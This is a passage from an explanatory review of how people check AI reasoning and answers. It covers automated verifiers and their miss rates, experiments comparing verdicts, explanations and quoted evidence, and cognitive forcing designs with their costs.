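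### Trusting a step without a flag

A step without a flag may have passed the check or may never have been checked. About 42% of the sentences in Chen and colleagues' test made no checkable claim. Many such sentences are plans, and a bad plan can lead to a wrong answer even when every step that follows it is correct. A display should therefore distinguish "checked, no error found" from "not checked".

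Suppose a trace has 200 steps, ten of them wrong. At its average rates, ReasonDiag would flag eight of the errors and 18 correct steps. Two of the 174 unflagged steps would be wrong. An unflagged step is therefore less likely to be wrong than a random one (about 1% compared with 5%), but a reader who checks only the flagged steps would miss those two errors, and either could affect the answer.

Several AI reviews of the same work can all miss an error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated it. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify also found significant mistakes that the company's own review had missed, although the main conclusions held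 after correction.

OSVerify also misses errors. Nie and colleagues set it to reject no more than 5% of valid solutions and tested it with a deliberately weak model on research-level problems. It rejected 58% of the invalid solutions, or 62% after extra training, so more than a third still passed. A vote among repeated judgements rejected 36%.

Formal proof checkers offer much stronger assurance, but only about the statement they check. Lean, a widely used checker, verifies every line of a proof written in its own language. Sorani and colleagues explain that a reader then has to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement of the problem. The reader should also look for the command `sorry`, which lets a Lean file compile with part of the proof missing. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) notes that Lean's acceptance of a formal statement doesn't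 settle every claim in the accompanying paper.

### Verdict, reasons or evidence

A display can show a checker's verdict alone, the verdict with the checker's reasons, or the evidence without the verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing different parts of their fact-checker's output to separate groups of about 72 people each. The table gives the results for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

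| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasons and verdict | 86% | Worse |
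| Evidence, reasons, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing reasons with a verdict helped most when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, so it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Only quoted evidence without a verdict significantly improved overall accuracy. The quoted passages may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion. This fits the results of Si and colleagues with Wikipedia passages. The result may partly reflect which sentences were chosen, since the AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of them.

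*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, in which 162 people were asked to check facts that an AI had extracted from news articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation that supposedly came from a second AI checking the answer. The last three columns are estimates calculated from the paper's averages.

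| Help | Average time | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 71.5% | 26% | 9% | 1.97 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 64.7% | 19% | 16% | 1.87 |
| Second AI's explanation | 25.4 s | 86.5% | 60% | 2% | 1.83 |

People with the explanation missed far more errors, and they trusted the AI that extracted the facts more than the other groups did. But all three groups were similarly able to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′), so the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers. If the rates stayed the same, the explanation would lead to more correct judgements than the paragraphs whenever more than about 74% of the answers were right. The paragraphs would still be better where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer.

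The comparison is unfair to AI checkers because the second AI was told to justify the answer rather than check it, although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows the danger of a biased checker that people believe to be independent. A checker with neutral instructions would probably do less harm.

Neither experiment used reasoning traces, but a display could apply the same idea to the library problem. A display with only a verdict would mark step 4 as wrong. One with reasons would add that the model took a third of the wrong total. An evidence-only display would put "one third of the remaining books" and "90 books remain" beside step 4 and leave the judgement to the reader. ReasonDiag similarly lists a step's premises, but only after showing its verdict as a red circle.

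The best choice may also change as users gain experience. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of people, who had more practice by then. Accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the least certain sentences, showing the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help.

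## Making the reader judge before accepting

Users can ignore a checker's evidence as easily as they can skip a trace. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making users think before they can accept the model's output, for example by answering the question themselves first. In the original experiment, it reduced over-reliance on an AI's wrong suggestions from 64% to 48% but did not make people more accurate overall. Later experiments had mixed results, and most used short explanations, plans or advice rather than reasoning traces.

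The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis are meant to interrupt quick, intuitive judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people make similarly quick judgements about AI. They rarely evaluate each explanation but form a general rule about whether to follow the AI, and the presence of an explanation can itself make the AI seem more competent.

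### Five ways to force a judgement

| Design | Shortcut it is meant to block | How users can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the model's answer | Anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their own towards it | Enter any guess, then copy the model's answer |
| Hide the conclusion until the user has read the steps | Reading the steps only as support for a known answer | Scroll to the end and click |
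| Require a verdict on each step | Judging the whole trace by its general impression | Mark every step as correct |
| Leave part of the reasoning for the user to complete | Following along without working anything out | Enter whatever fits the next step |
| Impose a wait | Accepting the answer on a first impression | Do something else until the wait is over |

Having the reader answer first works well in the library problem if the reader gets 6 shelves, because the model's answer of 5 then shows that one of the two answers is wrong. But a reader who, like the model, takes a third of 120 books will also get 5, and will probably feel surer of it after seeing the model's answer. Answering first also takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

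Hiding the conclusion of a trace conceals very little, since anyone who reads "50 ÷ 10" can work out the answer. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people who had to press a button to see the answer after a full trace still overrated their own scores. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) also objects that the explanation still supports only the AI's recommendation, so the user has to think about the other options without help.

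Asking readers to judge each step makes them stop at step 4, but they will still approve 120 ÷ 3 = 40 if they check only the arithmetic. A more specific question, such as "Which books does the problem take a third of?", would direct their attention to the error. Judging every step is also impractical for long traces, since 200 steps at 15 seconds each would take 50 minutes.

Whether completing part of the reasoning helps the user find an error depends on which part is left blank. If the trace uses 120 books when only 90 remain, a user who fills in "120 ÷ 3 = __" enters 40 and leaves the error in place. Filling in "The school borrows a third of __ books" requires the user to work out that 90 remain. The software can't reliably choose the more useful gap without some idea of where the error might be.

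### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized, so people could discover the error by comparing the list with the photograph.

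The experiment had six conditions:

- **No AI.** People saw only the photograph.
- **Explanation.** The AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.
- **Uncertainty.** This was the same, except that the AI also gave its confidence when it was unsure.
- **On demand.** People had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- **Update.** People answered first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
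- **Wait.** The suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

The last three were the cognitive forcing designs. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, who answered 12 scored questions in each of two conditions. Some also saw exploratory designs that the paper does not report. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to replace.

| Average result | No AI | Explanation or uncertainty | Cognitive forcing |
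|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake when the AI was wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without AI. Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. If these rates stayed the same, forcing would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time.

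The reduction in over-reliance also applied only to the first half of the task. For the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, people followed the AI's wrong suggestion 30% of the time without forcing and 26% with it. This difference was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Trust and preference were slightly lower, but not significantly. The main evidence for a trade-off is that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. But, as with Graphionale, they may have given lower ratings because they noticed more of the AI's mistakes.

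The three forcing designs (answering first, asking for the AI's suggestion and waiting) did not differ significantly in performance or ratings, so the experiment can't show which works best.

### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, as in the Graphionale experiment. Among high scorers, forcing reduced agreement with the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. The drop among low scorers, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, forcing also significantly increased the share of correct complete decisions among high scorers, from 2% to 11%. The increase among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, was not significant.

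The researchers conclude that forcing could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a significant effect in only one group doesn't show that the effects differ. When the AI was wrong, forcing made both groups better at choosing the right ingredient to replace, by 21 points for high scorers and 17 for low scorers.

High scorers, however, trusted the AI less with forcing (3.56 out of 5) than without it (3.89), and they also liked the system less. Low scorers gave nearly the same ratings either way. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter designs might suit people less inclined to think hard, because they may benefit more and seem to mind less.

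### Answering first and withholding the conclusion

Later work with language models suggests that forcing often makes people rely less on good advice as well as bad. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two law school test questions and estimate the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Everyone answered once alone and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice contained guidance but not the answer.

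People who received this indirect advice were better at sticking with their own judgement when the AI was wrong, but they needed significantly more time. The designs that Bo and colleagues tested generally reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. The only exception was a simple warning to verify the AI's advice, which improved appropriate reliance on the law school questions but not on the jars. A one-line notice can therefore sometimes help as much as a design that demands more work. The comparison group also answered first, so the experiment shows the added effect of hiding the answer, but not the effect of answering first.

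In writing tasks, people can get around forcing by keeping both their own answer and the AI's. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 people wrote customer-support replies based on company documents, with suggestions from an AI that sometimes invented information. Before using a suggestion, they had to read the source, highlight text or write their own reply, depending on the design. Forcing improved the quality of the replies overall, but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented information. People often added the AI's text to a reply that was already correct, even when the two conflicted. In the library problem, this would mean writing "6 shelves" and then pasting the model's argument for 5 underneath.

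A hidden answer can also confuse people. *VArify* (2026) describes a system for checking AI answers about food science. The system shows a preview of the evidence before the answer. One participant used the wait to inspect a graph of the evidence, as intended. Another found the sequence confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the control that revealed the answer. A language model writes the summary in the preview, so people who trust the summary may inspect the evidence less closely and miss what the summary leaves out.

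### Partial explanations

Giving people only part of an explanation forces them to work out the rest, but it also takes away information they could use to check the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths, and 210 people who corrected spelling and grammar. All of them received an AI's suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

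Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Any benefit from making people think harder was therefore smaller than the benefit of the missing information. This result fits Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. It suggests that an interface should ask users to fill in a missing step of a reasoning trace only if it then shows them the original step for comparison.

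### Questions about individual steps

Some designs show the whole output and ask questions about its parts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI plans for writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a city council meeting. Each of 214 people reviewed five plans and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step.

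After first looking at the plan and draft, one group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted significantly fewer flawed outputs than those who answered "what if" questions about what might go wrong, but neither group differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, though. The difference in acceptance may also come from how specific the questions were, since GPT-4o suggested assumptions for each step, whereas the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. Neither kind of question had a right or wrong answer, so people could move on without thinking carefully.

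A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, gave the opposite ranking. In that analysis, people gave less accurate feedback with the assumption questions than with no questions. The ranking of the tasks also reversed, with flawed plans seeming easier to judge than sound ones. This may be because the second analysis accidentally counted mistakes as correct responses. If so, correcting the error would make it favour the assumption questions over no questions. The published analyses conflict, so the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question.

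Thinking-box, a system from the South Korean university KAIST, asks people to check an AI's answer sentence by sentence. Its prompts draw on common patterns in AI-generated falsehoods but do not include a verdict on whether a sentence is true. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) reports a study of 16 people who used the system. Thinking-box significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims, but it took more time and mental effort than receiving a model judge's verdicts.

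Unlike a verdict, a neutral prompt can't misjudge a sentence. It also appears on sentences that a model judge would have missed. However, people have to check every line, including the correct ones. KAIST's summary gives no figures for the size of the improvement or the extra time. It also doesn't include how often people rejected true sentences, so the prompts may only have made them more suspicious.

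People's own impressions are a poor guide to whether such prompts work. O'Sullivan and Schofield's 2019 randomized trial, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, had physicians diagnose a standardized case with or without an exercise designed to counter bias. The physicians believed the exercise was effective, but it did not improve their accuracy.

### When forcing is worth the time

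Forcing takes time on every answer but can prevent over-reliance only on the wrong ones. With all costs in minutes, it is worth using if:

p × H × M > t + (1 − p) × F × R

Here p is the share of answers that are wrong, t is the extra time per answer, H is the increase in the hit rate, and F is the increase in the false-alarm rate. M is the time lost when a user misses an error, and R is the time lost when a user rejects a right answer.

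Suppose a model gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the interface can prompt the user to judge an answer before accepting it. Each prompt takes one minute. It raises the user's chance of catching a wrong answer from 40% to 60%, but also raises the chance of rejecting a right one from 5% to 10%. Each right answer rejected leads to ten minutes of unnecessary work. The interface can prompt the user on every answer, or only on 20 answers that seem risky, seven of which are wrong.

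| | Prompt on every answer | Prompt on 20 risky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors caught | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 |
| Extra right answers rejected | 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 | 13 × 0.05 = 0.65 |
| Time spent on prompts | 100 min | 20 min |
| Time lost to rejected right answers | 45 min | 6.5 min |
| Total time per extra error caught | 72.5 min | about 19 min |

Prompting on every answer is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than 72.5 minutes. If buying one shelf too few means spending half an hour on a second order, the librarian is better off without the prompts. A nurse checking drug doses would be willing to spend the time. But if only one answer in 100 were wrong, catching each extra error would take about 12.5 hours.

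The person answering the prompts may weigh this differently. The cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that an employee has little reason to do more than click through if the employer bears most of the consequences of a mistake.

### Prompting only on risky answers

Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. They suggest predicting these cases from the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. An automated checker could also trigger a prompt. In the example, this reduces the time spent per extra error caught from 72.5 minutes to 19, so the prompts would be worthwhile even for the librarian.

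The saving depends on what users do when no prompt appears. At the usual hit rate of 40%, they would catch 1.2 of the three errors outside the risky group. If they assumed that answers without a prompt were safe and stopped checking them, they would miss those 1.2 errors, which would cancel almost all of the gain from the 1.4 extra errors that the prompts had helped them catch. If the model's own uncertainty triggers the prompts, its confident errors will usually get none.

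In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026), who also worked on the study of partial explanations, points out that withholding an AI's suggestion may help a novice learn but feel tedious to an expert who can evaluate it directly. A system that adapts to the user has to judge their competence, which gives professionals less control over their own development. The earlier study also found that people engaged with partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. Forcing users to judge first may therefore fail on the hardest questions, where they most need to notice errors.

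### Habituation and lasting effects

De Jong warns that users may learn to respond to repeated prompts without engaging with them, as people do with familiar warnings. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people assign to language models, cites earlier evidence of such "alert fatigue" among physicians. Varying the prompts might slow this habituation. One brain-imaging study that de Jong cites found less habituation to warnings whose appearance changed. But a new colour or layout may draw users' attention to the prompt without making them read the reasoning step beneath it.

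The experiments were too short to measure habituation. Participants in the original experiment took 15 minutes on average, and those who reviewed AI plans took about an hour. Someone who uses a programming assistant all day could see more prompts in a week than any of these participants did. De Jong adds that employers who measure speed may not tolerate the delay, especially if a competing tool offers the same help without it.

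It is also unclear whether people keep checking once the prompts are gone. KAIST claims in its summary that Thinking-box fosters lasting habits of checking, but a single comparison with 16 people is little evidence for this. De Jong suggests that people may instead come to depend on the prompts and never develop the habit of questioning answers themselves. Ashktorab and colleagues found that people in the group that first had to write their own replies used more of the AI's text in tasks without this requirement, perhaps to make up for their earlier effort.

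To test for lasting effects, researchers could give one group prompts for several weeks and another group the same answers without prompts. They could then remove the prompts and compare how many new errors each group catches and how many right answers it rejects. Testing the first group at intervals while it still has the prompts would also show how quickly people get used to them.
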